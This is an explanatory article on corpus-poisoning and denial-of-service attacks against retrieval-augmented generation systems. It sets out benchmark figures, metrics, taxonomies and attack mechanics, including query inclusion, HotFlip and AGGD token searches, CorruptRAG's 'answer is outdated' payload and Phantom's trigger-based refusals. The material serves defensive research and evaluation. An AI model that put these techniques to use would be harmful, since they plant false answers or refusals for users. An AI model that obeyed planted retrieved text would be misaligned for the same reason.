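# Poisoning and denial-of-service attacks on retrieval-augmented generation: types, benchmark results and defences

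## How retrieval-augmented generation answers questions and how attacks on it are measured

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by fetching relevant passages from a text collection, the corpus, and giving them with the question to a language model, which writes the answer. RAG lets a model use material that is newer or more specialised than its training data. Search products such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews use it, as do assistants that search a company's own files. However, anyone who can add text to the corpus can influence the answers without changing the model. Adding passages crafted for this purpose is called corpus poisoning. The attacker may want the model to give a particular false answer, to refuse to answer, or to refuse only when the question contains a chosen word.

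Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, built a searchable index of the chunks and connected it to a text generator. They also showed that replacing the index updates the system's knowledge without retraining. This helps attackers as well as maintainers, because a change to the corpus takes effect as soon as the index includes it.

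### From question to answer

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" One passage that answers it describes the actor Sala Baker as best known for playing the villain Sauron.

Long before anyone asks the question, the system runs every passage through an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers, 768 of them in Karpukhin and colleagues' system). During training, the encoder learns to give a question and a passage that answers it vectors with a high similarity score, and to give mismatched pairs a low one. When the question arrives, a question encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The retriever, the component that scores passages, then compares the two by their dot product, which multiplies the vectors number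 by number and adds up the results:

$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)$$

Here $E_Q(q)$ is the vector of the question and $E_P(p)$ is the vector of the passage. The system combines the two only in this last multiplication, so it can compute all the passage vectors in advance. For a large corpus, it also uses an index that finds the highest-scoring passages approximately, without scoring every passage.

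The common alternative to the dot product is cosine similarity, which divides out the lengths of the two vectors and leaves only the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)}{\lVert E_Q(q)\rVert \, \lVert E_P(p)\rVert}$$

The dot product and cosine similarity give the same scores when all vectors have length 1, but otherwise they can rank passages differently. Suppose the question vector is (1, 0), passage A is (0.8, 0.6) and passage B is (2, 2). The dot product ranks B first, by 2 to 0.8, because B's vector is longer. Cosine similarity ignores length and ranks A first, by 0.8 to about 0.71, because A's direction is closer to the question's. An attacker who can tune a passage's vector can therefore raise its dot product score by changing its length as well as its direction.

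The retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages, the top-k. The system places them in a prompt with the question and a standing instruction to answer from the supplied text, and the language model generates a response. In symbols,

$$R = \text{LLM}\big(p_{\text{sys}},\, q,\, \mathcal{E}_k(q,\mathcal{D})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the corpus, $\mathcal{E}_k(q,\mathcal{D})$ the top-k passages for question $q$, and $p_{\text{sys}}$ the standing instruction.

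In the 2020 design, Lewis and colleagues ran the generator on each retrieved passage separately and added up the resulting probabilities, weighting each passage by its retrieval score. Most systems in the attack literature instead put all k passages into one prompt, so a poisoned passage sits next to genuine ones and the answer depends on how the model resolves the conflict. The model can also answer from what it learned in training. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the 2020 system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly, so pushing the right passage out of the top-k alone does not guarantee a wrong answer.

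Retrieval by learned vectors is called dense retrieval. The older approach matches keywords, and its standard scoring rule is BM25, which *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) sets out in this form:

$$\text{BM25}(q,p) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,p) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|p|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(t) = \log\left(\frac{N - n(t) + 0.5}{n(t) + 0.5} + 1\right)$$

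The sum runs over the words $t$ of the question. $f(t,p)$ is the number of times a word occurs in the passage, $|p|$ is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average passage length in the corpus. $N$ is the number of passages, and $n(t)$ is the number that contain the word. The constant $k_1$, typically 1.5, controls how quickly the score levels off as a word is repeated, and $b$, typically 0.75, controls how much long passages are penalised.

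Rare words count for far more than common ones. In a corpus of 2.68 million passages, a word found in ten of them has a weight of about 12.5, while a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. In a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies a word's weight by 1, two occurrences by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, and the multiplier stays below 2.5 however often the word is repeated. An attacker therefore gains much more by covering all the rare words in a question than by repeating one keyword.

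BM25 does badly on the Lord of the Rings question because the passage says "villain" where the question says "bad guy". Dense retrieval can match the two terms. On questions from Google searches, Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever returned a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. They also tested adding a weighted dense score to the BM25 score, which helped on some datasets but not others. Neither score is based on who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

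### Who can write to the corpus

Wikipedia is the most studied entry point, since anyone can edit it and many corpora come from it. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but corpora are usually built from periodic snapshots of the site. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) points out that a snapshot keeps a bad edit even if an editor reverts it soon after the page is copied, and shows that the time of copying is predictable. The paper studies training data, but a RAG corpus built from the same snapshot would contain the same bad edit. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that malicious edits could get into 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and its own attack needs only a handful of short passages per question.

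An attacker can add text to a corpus drawn from the open web by publishing a page, such as a fake news story or a page on a site set up for the purpose. A shopping assistant that searches customer reviews takes in text from anyone who can post one. Private collections are harder to reach from outside, but an employee with permission to add documents can poison them. These routes differ considerably in difficulty, but benchmark experiments do not measure this difference because they assume the text has already been inserted.

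Corpus poisoning leaves the model and retriever unchanged, and removing the poisoned passages removes the attack. An attacker who poisons training data instead has to place material before a developer collects it, and the effect ends up in the model's parameters. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reports that replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of a large image dataset, made a newly trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Adding five passages to a corpus of 2.68 million is a similarly small change, about 0.0002%, but it requires no training run. Zou and colleagues note that attacks through training are also hard to mount when a system uses a model or retriever released by a large company.

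The attacker also does not alter the user's question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) treats tampering with the question as a form of jailbreaking (getting round a model's safety training through its prompt). It excludes one published attack from its comparison because that attack requires changing the question. An attacker who has no contact with users can still affect everyone who asks the targeted question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 attack papers, and in 42 of them the attack begins by inserting content before retrieval.

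### The five datasets

RAG Security Bench (RSB), a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares 13 attacks and 7 defences. It uses five question-answering datasets, each with questions, known answers and a corpus to search. It also includes ten enlarged versions of these datasets with extra correct passages.

| Dataset | Where the questions come from | Questions | Passages in RSB's corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
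| Natural Questions (NQ) | Anonymised Google searches | 91,535 | 2,681,468, from Wikipedia |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages | 97,852 | 5,233,329, from Wikipedia |
| MS MARCO | Anonymised Bing searches | 909,824 | 8,841,823, from web pages |
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers writing about Wikipedia articles | 98,169 | 5,254,287 |
| BoolQ | Naturally occurring yes/no questions | 12,697 | 5,243,473 |

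Of the five corpora, only MS MARCO's comes from the wider web. Its 8.84 million paragraphs come from about 3.56 million documents that Bing retrieved, according to *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020).

Three of the five corpora in the table are more than 99% the same text. Zhang and colleagues built the SQuAD and BoolQ corpora by adding relevant passages from the original datasets to HotpotQA's corpus, about 21,000 for SQuAD and 10,000 for BoolQ. If an attack does better on SQuAD than on BoolQ, the difference probably comes from the questions and the few passages that answer them, and hardly at all from the size of the corpus. Studies can also use different corpora for the same dataset. For Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues searched 21 million passages, about eight times as many as RSB does.

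The people who wrote SQuAD's questions had the answering paragraph in front of them, so question and paragraph share many words, which affects retrieval. SQuAD was the only one of five datasets on which BM25 beat Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever, with a top-20 accuracy of 68.8% against 63.2%. They also warn that many SQuAD questions make little sense without their paragraph. BoolQ's yes/no questions each have only one wrong answer, so an attacker cannot choose which false answer to plant.

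### Accuracy and attack success rate

An attack experiment starts with a set of target questions. For each dataset and type of attack, Zhang and colleagues drew 500 questions at random and assigned each one the response the attacker wants. This was a wrong answer written by a language model for false-answer attacks, and a plain statement that the system doesn't know for refusal attacks. They put the questions to the unpoisoned system, discarded those that already produced the attacker's response, and sampled 100 of the rest. This selection makes the attacker's success rate close to zero before the attack.

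They report two rates over these questions. Accuracy is the share that the system answers correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that receive the response the attacker wanted:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[R_i = a_i\right]$$

where $M$ is the number of target questions, $R_i$ the system's response to question $i$, $a_i$ the response the attacker wants, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether two answers match, while Zou and colleagues checked whether the attacker's answer appears inside the response. The choice of method can shift the results.

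Accuracy and ASR need not add up to 1, because a response can be neither the right answer nor the planted one. On Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues tested the version of PoisonedRAG that works without access to the retriever's internals. ASR was 0.62 and accuracy was 0.27, so the remaining 11% of questions got some other response. Accuracy was 0.82 before the attack, so it fell by 55 percentage points, somewhat less than the ASR of 62%.

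Accuracy before the attack also varies with the type of attack, because each type uses a different filter to select questions. On the same dataset, it was 0.99 for the questions used in refusal attacks, probably because removing every question the system already declined to answer removed most of its failures. On BoolQ, it was 1.00 for the false-answer questions. This is almost automatic, because each BoolQ question has only one wrong answer, so removing the questions that already produce the attacker's answer removes the ones the system gets wrong. Each test has 100 questions, so gaps of two or three percentage points between attacks represent only two or three questions and mean little.

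### Retrieval F1

A third measure, the F1 score, concerns retrieval alone. Suppose the attacker inserts $N$ passages for a question and $r$ of them reach the top-k. Precision is the poisoned share of what the retriever returned, $r/k$. Recall is the share of the inserted passages that it returned, $r/N$. F1 combines the two, and the expression simplifies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2r}{k+N}$$

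Even when every inserted passage is retrieved, an attack's F1 score depends on how many passages the attacker inserted. At k = 5, the default for both Zou and colleagues and RSB, an attacker who inserts one passage and gets it retrieved has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. An attacker who inserts five and gets all five retrieved has an F1 of 1.0. If only two of the five are retrieved, the F1 is 0.4, which is still higher than for the attacker who inserted one.

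F1 values are comparable only between attacks with the same number of inserted passages ($N$) and the same k. An attacker who inserts five passages can reach an F1 of 1 at k = 5, but at most 0.67 at k = 10. When $N$ equals k, precision, recall and F1 are equal, which is why Zou and colleagues, who insert five passages at k = 5, report only F1 in their main results.

A high F1 means that the poisoned passages reached the model, but it doesn't measure how they affected the answer. As a baseline, Zou and colleagues inserted passages that consisted only of the target question. On Natural Questions, these passages filled all five retrieval places, for an F1 of 1.0, but the model gave the attacker's answer 3% of the time.

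## How the attacks are classified

To succeed, a poisoned passage must be among the top-k passages retrieved and then change what the model writes. RSB classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, which determines what the benchmark counts as a success. Attacks with the same goal can still differ in what the attacker must know, how many passages they need and what those passages contain.

### Three classes of goal

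In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks $M$ questions and a false answer for each. Zou and colleagues give the example of a system that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The attacker looks for the set of passages $\Gamma$ that produces as many of the chosen answers as possible:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big[\text{LLM}\big(p_{\text{sys}},\, q_i,\, \mathcal{E}_k(q_i,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big) = a_i\Big]$$

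Here $\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma$ is the corpus with the poisoned passages added, and the quantity to maximise is the ASR itself.

A denial-of-service (DoS) attack has the same form, with one refusal, $a_{\text{ref}}$, in place of the separate false answers:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big[\text{LLM}\big(p_{\text{sys}},\, q_i,\, \mathcal{E}_k(q_i,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big) = a_{\text{ref}}\Big]$$

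RSB's definition of denial of service is narrower than the usual one. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also counts text that sets the model a time-consuming task, tells it that it isn't allowed to use a tool, or corrupts the format of its output. A slow or garbled answer would not count as a successful attack under RSB's definition, because it isn't a refusal.

In a trigger-based DoS attack, the attacker chooses a trigger $\tau$ instead of a list of questions. The goal is an expected value over $Q_\tau$, the questions that contain the trigger:

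$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q_\tau}\,\mathbb{1}\Big[\text{LLM}\big(p_{\text{sys}},\, q,\, \mathcal{E}_k(q,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big) = a_{\text{ref}}\Big]$$

If the trigger is a company's name, the attacker wants the system to refuse every question that mentions the company, including questions nobody had asked when the attacker wrote the passages. The expectation covers only questions with the trigger, so a passage that blocked every question would also get a perfect score. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) call attacks with a trigger "backdoor attacks" and add the condition that they should activate only when the trigger is present. Testing for that requires a second measurement, on questions without the trigger.

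### What the attacker has to know

Most of these attacks are designed for an attacker who can add passages to the corpus but cannot read or delete existing ones. The attacker therefore doesn't know which genuine passages the poisoned ones will compete with.

Assumptions about the retriever vary more. In the white-box setting, the attacker has access to the retriever's parameters. Zou and colleagues argue that this is realistic because some products, such as NVIDIA's ChatRTX, use retrievers that anyone can download. They also cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows how it works.

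Papers define "black-box" differently, so two black-box success rates may come from attackers with quite different powers. In PoisonedRAG's black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor send it queries. Tran and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can send queries and see which documents come back, and so learn what kind of text the retriever favours. They use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who tunes passages on a substitute retriever and hopes they also work on the real one.

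Attacks also differ in the access they need to the language model. PoisonedRAG needs none. Tran and colleagues report that Phantom, a trigger-based attack, requires the parameters of both the retriever and the language model.

The attacker also needs to know something about the questions. Targeted poisoning and ordinary DoS attacks start from particular questions, while a trigger-based attack needs only a word that future questions will contain. CorruptRAG, a targeted attack, also requires the correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and argue that the attacker can get the correct answer by asking the system beforehand. The first author, Baolei Zhang, also led the work on RSB. They also assume that the attacker has no direct access to the language model. These assumptions can both be true if the attacker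 is an ordinary user of the system, which is easy to arrange for a public search product but harder for a company's internal assistant.

### How many passages the attacker inserts

PoisonedRAG inserts five passages per question by default, while CorruptRAG allows only one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues consider five unrealistic because it takes more resources, makes detection more likely and lets poisoned passages outnumber those supporting the correct answer. To see how many genuine passages an attacker would face, they ran 50 Natural Questions queries through an unpoisoned system and had GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, judge the relevance of the top five results. Most queries had fewer than three relevant passages, and only a few had four. The sample was small and a model judged it, but the result suggests that five poisoned passages would usually be in the majority.

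Limiting the attacker to one passage per question adds a constraint but doesn't change the goal. PoisonedRAG leaves the number of passages open, so an experimenter can also run it with one. Comparing the two attacks at their default settings therefore mixes the effect of the number of passages with the effect of their wording.

Comparing budgets also requires knowing how many questions each one covers. An attack on 100 target questions uses 500 passages at five per question, or 100 at one per question. NIST describes Phantom as needing a single poisoned document, but that document is meant to affect every question that contains the trigger. The UniC-RAG attack groups similar target questions and optimises a small set of passages shared across the groups.

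### How a passage is retrieved and what it contains

Many attacks build a passage from two parts. One part gets the passage retrieved, and the other, the payload, acts on the model. The simplest way to get a passage retrieved is query inclusion, which means putting the question in the passage. The attacker needs to know the question but doesn't need access to the retriever. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can instead search for wording that brings the passage's vector closer to the question's. Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent (AGGD) is one such search method and can be combined with different payloads.

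A payload can be false evidence, which states something untrue as fact, or an instruction to the model. The table compares seven attacks on these dimensions. A blocker document is the single passage used in jamming.

| Attack | Goal | Retriever's parameters | Passages inserted | How the passage is retrieved | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Chosen false answer | Not needed | 5 per question | Query inclusion | False evidence |
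| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Chosen false answer | Needed | 5 per question | Wording tuned to the question | False evidence |
| CorruptRAG-AS | Chosen false answer | Not needed | 1 per question | Query inclusion | Claim that the correct answer is outdated and the false one current |
| CorruptRAG-AK | Chosen false answer | Not needed | 1 per question | Query inclusion | The same claim, rewritten by a language model as connected prose |
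| Blocker document | Refusal | Not needed | 1 per question | Query inclusion | Text that leads the model to refuse |
| Phantom | Refusal or other behaviour when the trigger appears | Needed | 1 per trigger | Wording tuned to questions with the trigger | Instruction |
| AGGD | Retrieval; the rest depends on the payload | Needed | Varies | Wording tuned by a gradient-guided search | None of its own |

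Some pairs of rows differ on a single dimension. The two versions of PoisonedRAG use the same kind of payload and the same number of passages, so a gap between their success rates mostly reflects how the retrieval part works. The two versions of CorruptRAG differ only in how the payload is written. Phantom differs from a blocker document in almost every column, so a gap between those two would be hard to attribute to any one difference.

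### Two surveys that sort the attacks differently

Xu and colleagues give each attack three labels. The first is the point where the attacker first intervenes: before, during or after retrieval, or when extracting private material from the corpus. The second is the property the attack damages, which can be integrity (the system produces content the attacker chose), availability (it refuses or fails to answer) or confidentiality (it leaks protected text). The third is whether the attack targets known questions or future questions that the attacker cannot list in advance.

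The second and third labels show a gap in RSB's classes:

| | Known questions | Future questions |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Targeted poisoning | No RSB class |
| Availability | DoS | Trigger-based DoS |

An attack that slants every future answer about a product belongs in the empty cell. Researchers have published attacks of this kind. Xu and colleagues classify 31 of the 64 attack papers they cover as aimed at future questions or at records the attacker hasn't yet seen, but only one of the 15 evaluation studies they cover focuses on such attacks. They put RSB among the other 14, presumably because it scores every attack on a fixed sample, even though its trigger-based class concerns future questions.

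Tran and colleagues classify attacks by whether they harm accuracy, fairness or privacy. They split targeted attacks on accuracy into corpus poisoning, which inserts misleading evidence; backdoor attacks, which need a trigger; and prompt injection, which inserts instructions. They have no category for attacks on availability, so they list MutedRAG, which uses a model's safety guardrails to make it refuse ordinary questions, under targeted corpus poisoning alongside PoisonedRAG. Xu and colleagues group MutedRAG with attacks that cause refusals, and under RSB's definitions it would be a DoS attack.

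Phantom's classification varies even more. When an attacker uses it to cause refusals, it is a trigger-based DoS attack by RSB's definition. Xu and colleagues list it under both poisoning before retrieval and exploitation of retrieved text. Tran and colleagues classify it as a backdoor attack. NIST places it under indirect prompt injection (instructions that reach a model through material it reads), among the attacks on integrity. These classifications are compatible because the terms describe different aspects of an attack. "Corpus poisoning" refers to how the text gets into the corpus, "backdoor" to when it takes effect, and "prompt injection" to what it contains. Phantom fits all three, since its attacker inserts a passage, relies on a trigger and gives the model a command.

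RSB's scheme suits measurement because each class has a definite success condition. Xu and colleagues' scheme is more useful for deciding where a defence should act. For example, it shows that only 4 of 56 defence papers focus on the stage before retrieval, where most attacks begin. Tran and colleagues' categories help testers choose what to test for, because a filter designed to detect instructions can miss false evidence, and a backdoor will go undetected if the test doesn't include its trigger.

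### What RSB leaves out

RSB excludes PR-Attack for tampering with the question. The attack places a trigger in the prompt and optimises it together with the poisoned passages. An attacker who can only publish a web page or edit Wikipedia could not place the trigger.

RSB also omits three other kinds of attack, which fit its definitions poorly. One is GARAG, which introduces typing errors into documents to disrupt the system. It aims for any wrong answer, so there is no chosen answer $a_i$ to compare with the response. Another is the RAG Paradox attack, which depends on seeing which documents a working system returns and imitating them. An attacker who can only insert text cannot see those documents.

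Opinion manipulation attacks try to shift the stance of answers on disputed topics, where there may be no correct answer and a small change of emphasis can count as a success. Topic-FlipRAG, for example, is scored on how far it shifts answers across many questions about a topic, and Xu and colleagues warn against ranking such scores against ASR. RSB leaves these attacks out, which makes its results easier to compare. However, the results cover factual questions much better than product recommendations or political topics, where an attacker may care more about slant than about any single fact.

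### Whether prompt injection is a separate class

Zou and colleagues distinguish PoisonedRAG from prompt injection on the grounds that prompt injection is not designed to get a passage retrieved and its instructions are easier to detect. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which studies attacks with a single poisoned document, makes a similar distinction and describes its payload as declarative misinformation. NIST, by contrast, lists PoisonedRAG as a form of indirect prompt injection.

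Much of this disagreement is about definitions. NIST defines indirect prompt injection by the attacker's control over a resource that the system reads, so false evidence qualifies even if it contains no instruction. Zou and colleagues and *ToxicRAG* reserve the term for text that contains instructions.

On the narrower definition, prompt injection works better as a kind of payload than as a class of attack. Zou and colleagues' first distinction disappears once an attacker puts the target question in front of an instruction, because the passage is then retrieved in the same way as one from black-box PoisonedRAG. Their second distinction is about how conspicuous the payload is. The surveys also place few papers in a separate category. Tran and colleagues list one paper under prompt injection, and Xu and colleagues count one attack paper whose first point of intervention comes after retrieval.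 Those surveys include other attacks that carry instructions, such as Phantom, but put their main entries under backdoors or poisoning.

The line between instruction and evidence is blurred. CorruptRAG-AS claims that the answer supported by the other passages is out of date, which affects how the model weighs them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues chose this wording over an explicit instruction, which they expected defences to catch. A model that ignored every command in its retrieved passages could still accept the claim as evidence.

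## Getting a poisoned passage retrieved

A poisoned passage can influence an answer only if the retriever returns it. Zou and colleagues call this the retrieval condition. For a poisoned passage $P$ and a target question $q$, it is

$$P \in \mathcal{E}_k(q,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$$

For $P$ to be retrieved, at most k − 1 other passages in the poisoned corpus can score higher. The score it needs depends on the question. It is high when the corpus contains several passages that answer the question directly, but when there are none, almost any passage on the topic may score high enough.

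PoisonedRAG's second condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer after reading the passage. The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question scores very well but gives the model nothing to answer with, while a persuasive paragraph may not resemble the question closely enough to reach the top-k. Zou and colleagues therefore join two pieces of text:

$$P = S \oplus I$$

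Here $I$ is the payload and $S$ is the part that gets the passage retrieved. The attacker writes $I$ first, then chooses $S$ without changing $I$. The encoder turns the joined text into a single vector, so $S$ has to offset any distance that $I$ adds between the passage and the question.

Zou and colleagues also inserted payloads without $S$. F1 was 0.48 on Natural Questions and 0.36 on MS MARCO, so more than half of the payloads missed the top five. On HotpotQA, F1 was still 0.99, probably because its questions name specific people and works that any passage about the answer would also mention.

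### Query inclusion

In the black-box setting, $S$ is simply the target question. Adding it raised F1 to 0.96 on Natural Questions and 0.89 on MS MARCO.

Starting a poisoned passage with the target question works without access to the retriever because no text resembles a question more than the question itself. If a retriever uses the same encoder for questions and passages, a passage consisting only of the question gets the same vector as the question, so their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum. The top score is no longer guaranteed if the retriever uses separate encoders or the dot product, or if a payload follows the question. But any working retriever must still give high scores to text that shares a question's subject and wording. In Zou and colleagues' tests, passages consisting only of the question had an F1 of 1.0 on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

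The method also depends little on which retriever the system uses. Zou and colleagues tried three: Contriever, which was trained without labelled question–passage pairs; Contriever-ms, the same model trained further on MS MARCO; and ANCE, which was trained on labelled pairs. F1 stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 on Natural Questions and between 0.89 and 0.91 on MS MARCO. Corpus size also made little difference: F1 was 0.95 for the same Natural Questions targets with a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages, about eight times the size of the original corpus. Putting the question after the payload instead of before it lowered F1 by at most three percentage points.

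White-box access adds little to this. In that setting the attacker starts from the question and adjusts $S$ to maximise the score of the whole passage:

$$S = \arg\max_{S'}\ \text{sim}\big(q,\, S' \oplus I\big)$$

The adjustment took about 26 seconds per passage and raised F1 from 0.96 to 1.0 on Natural Questions and from 0.89 to 0.94 on MS MARCO. An attacker who already knows the question therefore gains little from access to the retriever's parameters. However, a passage that includes the question works for only that question, and a filter can look for the copied text.

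### Searching for wording that matches many questions

An attacker who wants one passage to appear for many questions, including some not yet asked, cannot copy them all into it. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, treated this as an optimisation problem. Given a set of sample questions $Q$, they looked for the passage $a$ with the highest mean similarity to all of them:

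$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E_Q(q)^\top E_P(a')$$

Writing a passage that will be retrieved is difficult because text is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), which the attacker can swap but not adjust gradually. The attacker can't feasibly try every combination, since a 30-token passage with a vocabulary of 32,500 has about $10^{135}$ possibilities.

Zhong and colleagues used HotFlip, a 2018 method for attacking text classifiers, to narrow the search. Inside the encoder, each token $t$ has its own vector $e_t$. The gradient of the similarity score with respect to that vector gives the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest. HotFlip treats the score as a straight line in that direction and estimates what would happen if another token $t'$ replaced $t$:

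$$\text{sim}(q,a_{t\to t'}) \approx \text{sim}(q,a) + (e_{t'}-e_t)^\top \nabla_{e_t}\,\text{sim}(q,a)$$

Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the current token's vector is (0.1, 0.4). Replacing that token with one at (0.9, 0.3) gives an estimated gain of 0.42, while one at (0.2, −0.6) gives 0.25. The current token contributes the same amount to every comparison, so the attacker can rank the entire vocabulary by $e_{t'}^\top \nabla_{e_t}\,\text{sim}(q,a)$ alone, averaged over the questions, using one gradient calculation and one matrix multiplication.

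The estimate is rough because replacing a whole token is a large jump and the true score doesn't change linearly. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) found that the gradient ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. HotFlip therefore uses the gradient only to produce a shortlist. At each step, the attacker picks a random position in the passage, gets the shortlist for that position, runs each candidate through the real encoder and keeps the best one if it raises the score.

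One passage can't be close to every question, so Zhong and colleagues first grouped the questions using k-means clustering, which assigns each question vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. They then optimised one passage per group. The resulting text is mostly gibberish with a few recognisable keywords, such as "rookie" and "bulls" in the passage for a group of basketball questions. A language model can easily distinguish such text from ordinary prose, and some defences rely on this.

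### How far a few passages reached in 2023

Zhong and colleagues tuned their passages on the training questions of Natural Questions and tested them on 3,452 other questions. They counted a success when at least one of their passages appeared in the top 20. This is an easier target than the top five that most RAG experiments use, and the measure doesn't involve a language model.

The table gives their success rates in per cent and those from a 2025 rerun of their code. DPR is the retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues introduced in 2020. The DPR-nq version was trained on Natural Questions, and DPR-mul was trained on several datasets.

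| Retriever | 1 passage (2023) | 10 passages (2023) | 50 passages (2023) | 1 passage (2025 rerun) | 50 passages (2025 rerun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 80.1 | 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 | 48.4 | 96.0 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 | 1.0 | 34.5 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

Zhong and colleagues inserted one poisoned passage into a corpus of 2.68 million, and the retriever Contriever placed it in the top 20 results for 84.2% of questions the passage had not been tuned on. The same method did not work against DPR-nq with one passage, and with 50 it succeeded on 18.8% of questions. With 500 passages, still less than 0.02% of the corpus, it succeeded on at least 50% of questions for every retriever they tested.

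Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the experiments in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. Most of their figures are close to the originals, but with one passage on Contriever-ms they got 48.4%, where the original paper gives 0.5%. They suspect a typing error and had received no reply from the original team. With 50 passages on DPR-nq, they got 7.0%, compared with 18.8% in the original. The contrast between Contriever and DPR appears in both sets of results, but the exact rates for retrievers in between are less certain.

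The passages worked well on other subjects. Fifty passages tuned for Contriever on Natural Questions were retrieved for 94.1% of questions in a finance collection and 69.6% in ArguAna, a small collection of debating arguments. However, they did not work with other retrievers. Success was below 0.5% even between Contriever and Contriever-ms, which share most of their training, and zero between unrelated retrievers. Li and colleagues tested seven retrievers against each other and also found rates of 0.0% for most pairs. This method is therefore likely to fail for an attacker who tunes passages on a substitute for the real retriever.

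BM25, which ranks passages by keyword matches, returned none of the passages tuned for Contriever. Zhong and colleagues then tuned 50 passages against BM25 itself, but this produced passages made of a single repeated word, such as "what", which also scored 0%. BM25 gives the most weight to a question's rare words, and different questions share few of them. A passage that contains one whole question has all of that question's rare words, so BM25's resistance to tuned passages should offer little protection against query inclusion.

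Zhong and colleagues' passages also had no payload. When Zou and colleagues used this method as a baseline on Natural Questions, the passages filled nearly all the retrieval places, with an F1 of 0.99, but the model gave the attacker's answer for only 1% of questions. Reserving room for a message makes the attack less successful. When Zhong and colleagues fixed a conspiracy claim at the start of each passage and tuned only the rest, success on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

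### Better and faster searches

Su and colleagues' search method, AGGD, differs from HotFlip in how it picks candidate swaps. HotFlip spends its whole shortlist on one randomly chosen position. If no swap there helps, it may choose the same position again and repeat the work. AGGD divides a shortlist of the same size among all the positions, taking only the highest-ranked replacements for each. If none raises the score, it moves on to the next-ranked replacements at every position. When Su and colleagues compared the shortlists on Contriever, AGGD's contained the best available swap more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's.

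Better shortlists helped most on ANCE, where success with one passage rose from 65.7% to 80.9% on Natural Questions. On Contriever it rose only from 91.1% to 92.5%, and on DPR-nq it was about 2% with either method. Gradients were not essential on Contriever, where choosing the candidate swaps at random still reached 80.2%.

These rates are much higher than the earlier ones because Su and colleagues searched a random sample of 10,000 passages instead of the full 2.68 million, so a poisoned passage had far fewer close competitors. For HotFlip with one passage on ANCE, the rate is 1.0% on the full corpus and 65.7% on the sample. The two experiments differ in other settings too, but most of that gap probably comes from the size of the corpus. The comparison between AGGD and HotFlip is sound because both were tested on the same sample, but the absolute rates are a poor guide to how either would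 perform on a full-sized system.

In white-box PoisonedRAG, replacing HotFlip with AGGD hardly changed the attack success rate. With GPT-4, a 2023 model, it rose from 0.96 to 0.97 on Natural Questions. AGGD had little room to improve on HotFlip, which already got every inserted passage into the top five results in Zou and colleagues' tests.

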